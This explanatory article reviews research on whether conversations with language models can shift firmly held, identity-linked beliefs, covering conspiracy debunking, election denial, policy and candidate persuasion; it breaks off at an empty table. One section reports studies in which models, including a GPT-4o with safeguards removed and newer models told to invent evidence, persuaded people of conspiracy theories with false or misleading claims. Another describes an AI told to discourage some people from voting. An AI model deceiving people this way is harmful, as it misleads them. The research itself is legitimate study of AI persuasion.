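# Can AI persuasion change strongly held, identity-linked beliefs?

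## Why strongly held beliefs were expected to resist evidence

AI persuasion is the use of a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can hold a conversation, to change what people believe, favour or do. Researchers usually study it by having people talk with a model such as GPT-4 Turbo or Claude for a few minutes and rate their views before and afterwards. They disagree about whether these conversations can shift people's most firmly held views, especially those that mark someone as a member of a party or a religion. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that short conversations with GPT-4 Turbo lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth, even among committed believers. Experiments on policies and election candidates have often found smaller shifts.

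The conspiracy result ran against two bodies of research. Psychologists had argued that people judge evidence by whether it suits their group, and political scientists had found that campaigns change very few votes. The psychologists' claim has since lost some support. The political scientists' claim has held up well, but mainly when people are choosing between candidates in general elections.

### Beliefs, attitudes and votes

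A factual belief is a view about what is or was the case, such as who carried out an attack. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a policy, person or group. A vote is an act, and people can cast one for reasons that have little to do with any particular fact. Changing one need not change the others. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) describes an earlier experiment in which correcting people's estimates of the number of immigrants in the United States had little effect on their attitudes to immigration. In other experiments it reviews, facts about crime, foreign aid and schools did change people's policy preferences.

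A strongly held belief is one that its holder rates as very certain, very extreme or very important. An identity-linked belief marks membership of a group, so giving it up harms the holder socially or personally. A belief can be one without being the other, though people often treat them as the same. Someone can be certain that a medieval king died of poison and lose no friends by changing their mind. A party member may repeat the party line on tariffs with little conviction and still face disapproval for dropping it in front of others.

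Researchers measure certainty by asking how sure a person is, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They measure extremity by how far an answer is from the middle of an agree–disagree scale, and they ask separately how much the issue matters to the person. For identity, they mostly use party affiliation as a proxy. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, used a seven-point scale from "Strong Democrat" to "Strong Republican". Carey, Chun and colleagues, in *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections*, asked Democrats and Republicans whether they were strong or "not very strong" partisans.

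Such questions measure attachment to a party, but they don't show that a given belief is a sign of belonging to it. Dan Kahan, the Yale law professor behind much of this research, doubts in a post for the Cultural Cognition Project that many people define themselves by ideological groups. He treats political outlook as a proxy for the ties people really care about. So if an experiment changes the minds of strong partisans, that alone doesn't show that the belief it changed was linked to their identity.

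### Identity-protective cognition

Kahan calls the main obstacle identity-protective cognition, which means judging evidence by whether it threatens the standing of one's group rather than by how good it is. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but a person whose opinion friends and colleagues regard as disloyal can lose their trust, and sometimes work. It therefore makes sense for the individual, if not for the country, to interpret the evidence as the group does. Kahan and colleagues add that very few facts become symbols of group membership; Americans do not split by party over antibiotics, for example.

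Their best-known experiment gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results to interpret. For some people the table concerned a skin cream, for others a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the researchers switched the column headings so that the same numbers supported opposite conclusions. Comparing only the largest counts in the table led to the wrong answer. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives a similar example, in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Comparing 223 with 107 makes gun control look harmful, but crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control (75%) than of those without (84%).

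Across all versions, 59% of people misread the table. When it was about the skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better and politics made no difference, but politics made a large difference when it was about the handgun ban. Among people with low numerical skill, those whose side the data supported were 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly than those whose side it went against. Among people with high skill, the gap was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled partisans use their ability selectively, working hard only when they dislike the easy answer.

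That conclusion, which would count against trying to persuade people with detailed argument, has not replicated well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test on 2,355 Americans and five divisive issues. Numerate people did better whether or not the answer suited their side. On gun control, the political gap was 19 points among the less numerate and only 2 among the more numerate, the opposite of the expected pattern. *Bayesian or biased?* also found that more analytic thinkers ended up closer to an unbiased standard. Stagnaro and colleagues did still find a simpler effect, that people were 9.3 points more likely to read a table correctly when the answer suited their politics.

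### The rival reading

Even that gap could arise because people start from different beliefs and trust different sources, not because they wish to protect the group. On this rival account, they update on evidence much as they should.

Under Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, two people can respond differently to the same evidence because they trust its source differently. Suppose two readers each think it 50% likely that a policy cuts crime, and both see a newspaper report that it does. The first thinks the paper would run that story with probability 0.8 if the policy worked and 0.2 if it did not. The report multiplies this reader's odds by four, raising the belief from 50% to 80%. The second thinks the paper likes the policy and would run the story with probability 0.6 either way, so this reader's belief stays at 50%. Neither reader is protecting an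 identity, but if trust in newspapers follows party lines, their two parties will respond to the report just as identity-protective cognition predicts.

Prior beliefs also make people resist evidence. A person with good reasons for a view will distrust a study that contradicts it, much as a cook would distrust a thermometer that read 60 degrees in the fridge.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the field's two standard designs cannot separate these accounts. In one, researchers describe identical methods as reaching a conclusion the person likes or dislikes, as with Kahan's switched columns. In the other, they attribute identical information to the person's own party or the opposing one. Both designs change the person's motive, but they also change how well the information fits earlier beliefs or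 how credible its source seems, so any difference in response could come from the motive or from these other changes. Stagnaro and colleagues tried to address this by adjusting for what people already believed about the issue, and the political gap shrank only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. That is decent evidence that some motivated reasoning exists, though adjusting for a stated belief probably does not capture everything a person knows or whom they trust.

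Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested whether party endorsements trigger motivated reasoning by showing people real ballot propositions with endorsements and reasons in varying order. For someone following Bayes' rule, the order should not matter. If an endorsement triggers motivated reasoning, however, it should affect how people interpret the information that follows, and so have more influence when it comes first. Endorsements from a person's own party had more than twice the influence of a reason in favour, but they had no more influence when they came first.

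Little and Nunnari then left out the political parties and assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. This time, it mattered whether people learned their side before or after reading the information. Among those who learned it afterwards, people arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those arguing against. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) also emphasises the situation, and argues that earlier research does not justify claims of pervasive partisan bias.

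These accounts lead to different predictions about AI. If people resist evidence mainly because they distrust its source, a chatbot with no party label and a large stock of checkable facts might persuade them more than a partisan opponent would. If arguing triggers the bias, the chatbot's success depends heavily on whether the conversation feels like a debate. Even Nyhan and Reifler, who explained resistance as motivated reasoning, accepted that people give in to unwelcome evidence when there is enough of it and it is clear enough.

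### The backfire effect and its decline

Nyhan and Reifler found that a correction could strengthen the belief it was meant to correct, which they called a backfire effect. In four experiments in 2005 and 2006, they gave people mock news articles containing a politician's misleading claim, with or without a correction. One article quoted President Bush implying that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. According to *Nudges in a post-truth world*, conservatives who also read the official finding that Iraq had no such weapons agreed more strongly that the weapons had existed than conservatives who saw no correction. Nyhan and Reifler proposed that the effect comes from counter-arguing, in which people who work hard to rebut a correction end up with more arguments for their original view in mind than they had before.

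Their statistical model distinguishes backfire from resistance. It lets the effect of a correction vary with ideology, as β₁ + β₃ × Ideology. For the group inclined to hold the false belief, a total of zero means the correction had no effect (resistance), and a positive total means it increased belief in the false claim (backfire).

People often resist correction, but there is now little evidence for a backfire effect, in which arguing with committed people hardens their beliefs. *Processing political misinformation* found no backfire in two experiments, and notes that Nyhan and Reifler's 2005 Iraq result did not recur in 2006, when the correction moved conservatives toward the accurate belief. In the largest test, *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) enrolled more than 10,100 people and chose 52 issues on which backfire seemed likely, but could not produce it on any of them.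 According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections had a significant effect on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

There is better evidence for a narrower worry, that people may accept a correction without changing their related beliefs. Carey and colleagues, including Nyhan and Reifler, tested this after the 2022 election for governor of Arizona, which Republican Kari Lake narrowly lost. Lake and her allies falsely claimed that ballot-printing faults were part of a plot against conservative areas. In December 2022, the researchers showed 2,896 Americans either a fact-check of the claim or an article about birdwatching. The fact-check lowered belief that only conservative areas had problems by 0.27 points on a four-point scale, and belief that Lake's opponent had won through fraud by 0.06 points. It had no measurable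 effect on confidence in the 2022 or 2020 national elections, or on beliefs about how common fraud was.

This may be partly because more than half of the sample already had full confidence in the vote counts and could not gain any more. People outside Arizona also may not have cared much about its governor. Still, Carey and colleagues cite earlier evidence of the same pattern, in which fact-checks of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign claims lowered belief in the claims without changing what people thought of the candidates. By analogy, a chatbot could talk someone out of a story about ballot printers without changing their conviction that elections are rigged.

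### Minimal effects

Political scientists also expected persuasion to have little effect, based on voting studies that Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and their co-authors published from the 1940s on. These studies gave rise to the "minimal effects" finding, that campaigns and media rarely change many people's votes or settled views. Later scholars largely rejected it. One common objection was that rival campaigns might each have real effects that cancel out.

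Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, revived the idea with evidence that avoids this objection. They pooled 40 field experiments and added nine studies of their own. Most of these experiments randomly assign individual voters to receive campaign contact or not, so an opposing campaign cannot aim its reply at the contacted voters alone. Their best estimate was that contact within two months of a general election persuades about one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate was one in 175.

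In Kalla and Broockman's own studies, canvassers asked voters at the door which issue mattered most to them, then made their case on that issue. Nearly all of these studies also found no effect on votes. This is a reason to doubt that an AI system could win votes simply by holding a conversation and fitting its arguments to the listener.

Campaign contact did move votes on ballot measures, by about three points, and it had effects in primaries, where every candidate belongs to the same party. It also worked many months before a general election, but those effects had disappeared by election day. Kalla and Broockman argue that this is because most voters in a general election get the information they want from the party label, and because they have heard many competing arguments by the end of the campaign.

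If this research tradition applies to AI, we should expect almost no effect on candidate choice late in a general election, effects of a few points on ballot measures, and early gains that fade. The research is much less informative about conspiracy theories, which are factual beliefs and usually not voted on. Kalla and Broockman also acknowledge that someone might still develop more persuasive messages, and it is unclear whether LLMs have done so.

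### How to read an effect

Suppose a man rates his belief in a conspiracy theory at 80 out of 100, and a conversation lowers the rating by a fifth, to 64. A journalist could correctly report this as a 20% drop or a 16-point drop. The man is less sure than he was, but he still believes the theory.

The treatment effect in an experiment is the average change among people who had the persuasive conversation minus the average change in a control group who did not. If the average falls by 16 points in the first group and 3 points in the control group, the effect is a 13-point drop.

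An average change in belief doesn't show how individual people changed. A hundred believers might all start at 80 on a 0-to-100 scale and finish at an average of 64. All of them may have dropped to 64, in which case nobody crossed the midpoint. Twenty may have dropped to zero while the other eighty stayed at 80, which makes twenty converts. Or ninety may have fallen to 60 while ten rose to 100, so the persuasion backfired for one person in ten. Only the spread of individual changes can distinguish these cases.

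The studies also use different scales. The 0.27 in the Arizona study is on a four-point scale, which has only three steps, so it equals about 9 points out of 100 and is closer to 16 than it looks. A three-point effect on votes is a different kind of measure, because it means that a net three people in every hundred changed their choice.

All of this describes one moment. To learn whether a change lasts, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions again weeks or months later. When Carey and colleagues did so in January 2023, a month or more after the fact-check, the 9 points had shrunk to fewer than 4.

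## Experiments on conspiracy beliefs

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand started from the idea that earlier attempts at debunking had failed because a standard rebuttal misses most of the reasons people have for their belief. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people may believe the same theory for quite different reasons. An LLM can respond to whatever each person brings up.

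### The 2024 study

In the first of two experiments, American adults described a conspiracy theory they found credible, then the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the description in one sentence, and participants rated their belief in that sentence from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). The researchers excluded people who did not describe an actual conspiracy theory or who rated theirs below 50.

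They then randomly assigned 60% of participants to discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The other 40%, the control group, talked with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs are better. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. In the treatment group, the model received the person's theory, reasons and rating, and an instruction to argue persuasively against the theory. Each conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Participants then rated the same sentence again.

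In the first experiment's results as first published, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. The effect was 12.3 points in a second experiment, which used a differently worded opening question. The treated groups lost 21% and 19% of their starting belief, hence the often-quoted "fifth". In the first experiment, 27.4% of treated participants finished below the midpoint of the scale, meaning they no longer leaned towards the theory, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

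The researchers asked people in the first experiment to rate their theory again after 10 days and after two months. Neither rating differed detectably from the one they gave right after the conversation. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. The effect of the Arizona fact-check was much less durable, shrinking by more than half in about a month.

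Participants' belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation did not cover also fell slightly. Participants rated 15 popular theories before and after the conversation. For the theories they believed at the start, ratings fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 in the control group, and a gap of about 5 points remained after two months.

Later evidence of this spillover is mixed. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports experiments on theories about events still in the news, including the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Debunking theories about Kirk's death did not make people less conspiratorial about a later mass shooting. It may have lowered their belief in other popular theories by 3.3 points, but that estimate fell to 2.3 and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for who had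 returned for the follow-up.

### The correction

In June 2026, *Science* issued an expression of concern about the 2024 study, which it had published. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan, the journal's communications director, lists two faults. The analysis code did not apply the screening rules as the manuscript described, and an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. Readers therefore had trouble reproducing some of the published values.

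The authors had reported the problems to the journal and supplied a new analysis. Costello said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that none of the findings or conclusions would change. Brendan Nyhan, who had once reported the backfire effect, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. This independent support is valuable because Costello, Pennycook or Rand co-wrote many of the later studies.

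Costello, Pennycook and Rand published corrected files in September 2026, in a new version of *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The corrected samples contain 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The primary analyses use the 2,044 who rated their belief both before and after the conversation, whereas the original paper counted 2,190 believers. Costello and colleagues still report an average reduction in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The main result therefore looks safe, but the exact figures from 2024 look less so, especially those for small groups of participants.

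### Committed believers

One of those small groups, the people who rated the theory most important to their personal beliefs or their understanding of the world, is especially relevant here. Participants gave this rating before the conversation, and the effect shrank as importance rose. Among people at the top of the scale, the effect was 5.8 points as first published, between a third and a half of the two averages. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 11.4, so the true effect could be close to zero or close to the average, and even a modest change in the sample could noticeably change the estimate.

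The results were more hopeful for other signs of commitment. A second statistical method, which uses many characteristics of a person at once, gave a median effect of 9.7 points for people who called their theory "extremely important". People who endorsed nearly all of the 15 popular theories moved by 9.1 points.

Strongly held beliefs therefore seem to move, though probably by less. But rated importance is not a measure of group identity.

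Belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election is closer to a sign of group membership, since Donald Trump and his allies promoted them and Republicans believe them far more often than Democrats do. The published effect for these theories was 10.6 points (interval 5.5 to 15.7). Across all theories, the effect did not consistently vary with political orientation or extremism, but it was larger among people who trusted AI or institutions more.

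The participants were Americans who take online surveys for money. Costello and colleagues acknowledge they do not know whether the method would work on people active in conspiracy groups, who stand to lose the most friends by giving up their beliefs.

### Why the conversations work

*Just the Facts* (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which mattered. In different versions, the researchers told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, had the AI inform people without trying to persuade them, or halved the length of its replies. An earlier abstract of the paper describes eight versions and 1,297 participants. The effect survived nearly all of the changes, but when the AI had to persuade people without facts or evidence, the researchers first reported no effect and later a substantially reduced one.

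The debate result is mildly surprising, because Little and Nunnari found that people interpret evidence with more bias when they know which side they must argue. Perhaps a conversation labelled a debate does not feel like one if the other party stays polite and keeps producing facts.

A single message that addressed the person's theory worked as well as a conversation, so the back-and-forth may add little. None of these changes removed the tailoring, so they show that the facts are needed, but not how much it helps to choose facts that answer a person's stated reasons. Some indirect evidence suggests that it should help. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, examined the arguments of 112 people who believed in the "Great Replacement", a supposed plot to replace white Christians. 60% of the claims in support of it were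 each made by only one person, so a leaflet could have answered only a fraction of them.

Another possibility is that people listen because they see a machine as neutral. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested this on 955 people by varying whether they believed the AI was human. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that this made no difference. However, Rabb and colleagues describe the supposed human as an expert, who has no party label either. The same facts might be less persuasive coming from a political opponent.

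### Antisemitic theories

Rabb and colleagues chose to study antisemitic conspiracy theories because they have a long history and are tied to religious, ethnic and political identity. In January 2025 they recruited 1,224 American adults who believed at least one of six such theories, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Some participants discussed their theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers had told to debunk it, and others talked with the model about working from home. A third group only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no arguments against it.

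The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the unrelated chat and 9.3 points compared with the bare statement. The second comparison helps rule out the possibility that people merely gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since the statement made that answer equally obvious. Democrats and Republicans responded alike. The conversation worked somewhat less well for people who believed the most antisemitic theories and for those who liked Jews least.

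Attitudes were harder to change. Across the whole sample, the conversation had no detectable effect on how favourably people rated Jews. Among the 266 who began with an unfavourable view, it raised ratings by 7.3 points out of 100. Dropping a false belief can apparently soften the attitude that goes with it, at least in people whose ratings had room to rise.

About five weeks later, Rabb and colleagues surveyed the same people again, and 896 responded. They estimated that 49% of the original effect remained. The treated group's average belief had risen only slightly since the conversation. It was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 straight after it, and 70.3 at the follow-up. The effect shrank mostly because belief in the control group had declined without any debunking. Without a control group, the change would have looked far more durable than it was.

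Rabb and colleagues call these beliefs identity-linked, but they did not measure what believers would lose by giving one up. They did find that people who endorsed more of the theories rated Jews less favourably, but disliking an outside group is different from depending on the approval of one's own. A person may hold such views privately and have friends who would welcome a change of mind.

### Election denial among Republicans

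It is easier to argue that doubting the 2020 election marks a person as a Republican. In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues cite a September 2024 Gallup poll in which 84% of Democrats but only 28% of Republicans were confident that votes in the coming presidential election would be counted accurately. That gap could also arise because Democrats and Republicans trust different news sources, but the Republican Party's leader had made doubting the 2020 result a matter of loyalty, which is true of few conspiracy theories.

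*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, run before the 2024 election, on 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud. For some participants, GPT-4 Turbo answered their specific claim with facts. For others, it also received a summary of their values and tried to fit its arguments to those values without making this obvious. For comparison, some participants talked with a model that contradicted them but was told not to use evidence or reasoning. The second experiment added a control group that debated cats and dogs.

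*Supplementary Materials for Dialogues on Democracy*, by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, reports small effects. Compared with the chat about pets, the fact-based conversation lowered people's confidence in their own claim by 4.4 points and their belief that fraud had changed the result by 3.6 points. Compared with bare contradiction in the first experiment, it lowered them by 4.1 and 3.7 points. The values-based version had smaller estimated effects of 2.2 and 2.4 points, although the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. Fitting the argument to people's values had no visible advantage over answering their claim.

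Facts mattered more for the specific claim than for the wider belief. In the second experiment, contradicting people without giving facts did not change their confidence in their own claim, but it lowered by 2.3 points their belief that fraud had changed the result. That drop was not reliably different from the one the facts produced. Neither experiment changed expectations about whether votes would be counted fairly in 2024. The Arizona fact-check had much the same limit.

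These effects are less than half of the 10.6 points in the 2024 study. A plausible reason is that everyone in the newer experiments was a Republican, 87% had voted for Trump in 2020, and another election with Trump on the ballot was approaching. The sample's source is an unlikely explanation. Hopkins and colleagues recruited through Lucid, whose respondents pay relatively little attention, but Costello, Pennycook and Rand had found an 11-point effect with a Lucid sample. Still, the two studies differ in other ways, and the older estimate is imprecise.

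The data from Hopkins and colleagues support the claim that many of the firmest deniers could be persuaded at least somewhat. In the first experiment, the fact-based conversation lowered the confidence of the "die-hards" in their own claim by about 6 points. Hopkins and colleagues also report that the strongest deniers changed the most, but their supplementary models give little support for this. The effect did not vary consistently with starting belief, and in one model it was weaker among people who believed more strongly at the start.

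Stagnaro and colleagues gave participants much more information. In the four days before the 2024 election, conservative Republicans received about 24 learning modules on subjects such as non-citizen voting and the chain of custody for ballots. The modules addressed false claims from both parties, including the Democratic claim that Trump's campaign had worked with Russia to alter vote tallies in 2016. Participants earned money for learning the facts but not for changing their minds. A control group studied the three branches of government in the same format. An AI tutor could answer questions, but its role was to explain the material, so the study is evidence about the effects of information more than about AI persuasion.

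Among the 871 participants, confidence in American elections in general rose by 9.6 points compared with the control group, and confidence in the 2020 election rose by 10.9. Those who started out distrustful gained about 15 points on each measure. Confidence in the coming election also rose by 8.5 points, although the modules never discussed that election and the shorter conversations had not increased trust in it. The effect held among the 93 participants who best fitted the demographic profile of a typical Republican, such as white men over 35 who had voted for Trump twice.

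Two weeks later the gains had shrunk to about 3.5 points. Trump had won the election in the meantime, which may have raised trust in the control group too. Some people also dropped out because the study took too long, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to information. Even so, the results are consistent with the idea that changing a partisan belief takes a great deal of evidence, and that the effect fades once people return to their usual sources. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that identity-protective cognition makes such beliefs immune to evidence.

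### AI that argues for conspiracy theories

If facts persuade people, invented facts might too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with an AI that argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, the AI was a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief started at an average of 55, then rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as persuasive as this one in both directions.

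People also rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative and its arguments as stronger. They could not check its claims during the conversation, so the earlier debunking results show that people respond to what looks like good evidence, but not that they can tell good evidence from bad. Debunking did produce large changes more often than promotion, moving 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7%.

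Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, almost as much as before. When told to promote a theory under this rule, the model failed to do so in about 15% of conversations, often arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. In the rest, it could still mislead without saying anything false, by stressing suggestive details and leaving out context.

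Newer models differed widely in their effect on belief when the researchers told them they could invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued for the opposite position, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

The damage could be reversed, at least immediately. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people less convinced than they were at the start. People were also reluctant to share what they had come to believe. Promotion by Claude or Grok raised the share willing to post in favour of the theory by only about 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance, whereas debunking cut it by about 24.

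Party and ideology did not predict whose beliefs were easiest to change in either direction. But these participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, so they had no settled position to defend and probably little social standing to lose by changing their minds. Costello and colleagues leave to future work whether an AI could make a firm sceptic doubt their position or make a committed believer harder to persuade.

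## Experiments on policies and candidates

One might expect AI to influence political attitudes less than conspiracy beliefs. Enough evidence can settle whether a conspiracy took place, but rarely whether a country should have a carbon tax, because people's answers to that question also depend on their values and loyalties.

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Some participants read a single persuasive message written by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, while others read a neutral text. Compared with the neutral text, the AI messages raised support by 3.6 points out of 100 for a smoking ban, 1.8 for a ban on assault weapons, and an average of 3.2 for four other policies, including a carbon tax. Messages written by ordinary people were about as persuasive.

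In the smoking and gun experiments, the AI messages had more effect on people who already leaned towards the policy and on people who identified more strongly as Democrats. The estimated effect was 5.2 points greater for a strong Democrat than for a strong Republican, a difference larger than the average effect. Identity-protective cognition would predict this. But every message argued for the ban, and gun control is a Democratic cause, so the arguments may simply have fitted what Democrats already believed.

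### Conversations and the volume of facts

Conversations with newer models had larger effects. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and rated the statement again.

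A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. *Just the Facts* found no such advantage for conversation when debunking conspiracy theories, but its single message addressed the person's own theory, and GPT-4o's 200-word message had room for few facts.

The number of facts mattered a great deal. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models different instructions on how to persuade. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Two psychological techniques did worse than this basic instruction: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences. If people mainly resist facts that threaten their group, these techniques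 should have had an advantage, although the models may have been bad at using them.

The extra facts were often wrong. When told to supply information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling one model to make up information increased its false claims slightly but did not make it more persuasive, so the errors do not seem to be what persuaded people.

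Across the conditions tested, people who initially disagreed with the statement moved by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants. For the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that opponents moved by 26.1 points. However, someone who rated a statement at 40 out of 100 counted as disagreeing with it, and many of the 707 issues probably had little to do with party loyalty. The experiments show that AI can move people who disagree, but they don't establish that it can move people whose identity is at stake.

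The effects also faded. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of the initial change, whereas the effect on conspiracy beliefs had not detectably declined after two months.

### Does it help to know the listener?

Many people worry that AI will be especially persuasive if it knows whom it is talking to. Researchers use the term "personalization" for giving a model information about a person so that it can fit its arguments to them. The evidence on whether personalization makes AI more persuasive appears to conflict.

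Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people briefly debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received facts about the participant such as age, education and political affiliation. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, which corresponds to an 81% increase in the odds of greater agreement.

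Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. In the simplest of their three methods, they gave the model the person's initial rating and their explanation of it. In the other two, they also used demographic and political information to train the model or to select its replies. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team compared. The 81% figure compares a personalized AI with a human without personal information, so it combines any advantage GPT-4 has over people with any advantage of knowing the listener. The 0.43-point figure compares AI with and without that information. GPT-4 without personal information did not reliably beat the human debaters, which suggests that the information helped. However, the experiment spread its 900 participants over 12 conditions, so it could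 not measure that contribution precisely.

The two figures also use different units. An 81% rise in odds measures how often one persuader outperforms another. A small shift in average opinion can produce a large rise in odds if opinions usually change little. Salvi and colleagues also used a structured debate, whereas the British participants had an open-ended chat.

In an open-ended chat, people reveal a lot about themselves, and a model can respond to what they say without having information about them beforehand. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of advance information, and the value of answering a person's stated concerns could be much larger. However, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither customized nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message on controversial American issues.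 Personal data probably gives AI a small advantage on average, which fits the election-denial experiments, where tailoring arguments to Republicans' values had no visible benefit.

### AI against expert persuaders

A 10-point shift is hard to interpret without knowing how far a skilled person could move the same audience. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several frontier models with human persuaders on ten British policy questions. The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The people being persuaded did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

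The AI models moved people about 13 points more than a non-political chat did. Ordinary participants moved them 4.7 points, canvassers 6.9 and debaters 8.3. Debaters who returned after about eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI, reached 9.7, but this improvement could have been due to chance. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from how many claims it can make. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that people largely could not tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

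Among people who began opposed to the policy, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group. The debaters had chosen the ten issues by voting on which they expected to argue most persuasively, and all the other persuaders, including the AI, used the same issues. This gave the humans a fair chance, but it probably also selected questions on which opinion was easier to shift. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did not test whether the opinions were tied to a party or any other group, so the 48% figure provides little evidence about people with something to lose by switching.

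In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers surveyed the participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their views on the policies, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), about 14% of its original size. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Any remaining effect is notable after a single conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. But most of the people who changed sides had presumably changed back, or had only been a few points past the middle of the scale.

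### Candidates

Attitudes to presidential candidates are more closely tied to identity, particularly in the United States, where voters have little reason to consider anything beyond a candidate's party. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

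In the American experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference on a scale from 0 for Kamala Harris to 100 for Donald Trump. Each person named either the policy issue or the personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for a randomly chosen candidate and was instructed to be respectful and use facts. The AI also encouraged people who already supported its candidate to vote and discouraged others from voting.

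Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris AI moved about 4 points towards Harris, and Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Trump AI moved about 2 points towards Trump. People who already supported the AI's candidate moved less, partly because many were already near the top of the scale.

Reports of the Canadian and Polish experiments often give an effect of about 10 points. This is the gap between people who talked with one candidate's AI and people who talked with the other's, so it isn't comparable with the figures of 4 and 2. Each AI shifted opinion by about 5 points toward its own candidate. The table shows the gap between the two AIs in all three countries, both in preference and in the share of people who intended to vote for each candidate.

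| Election | Participants | Gap in preference (0–100 scale) | Gap in intended votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
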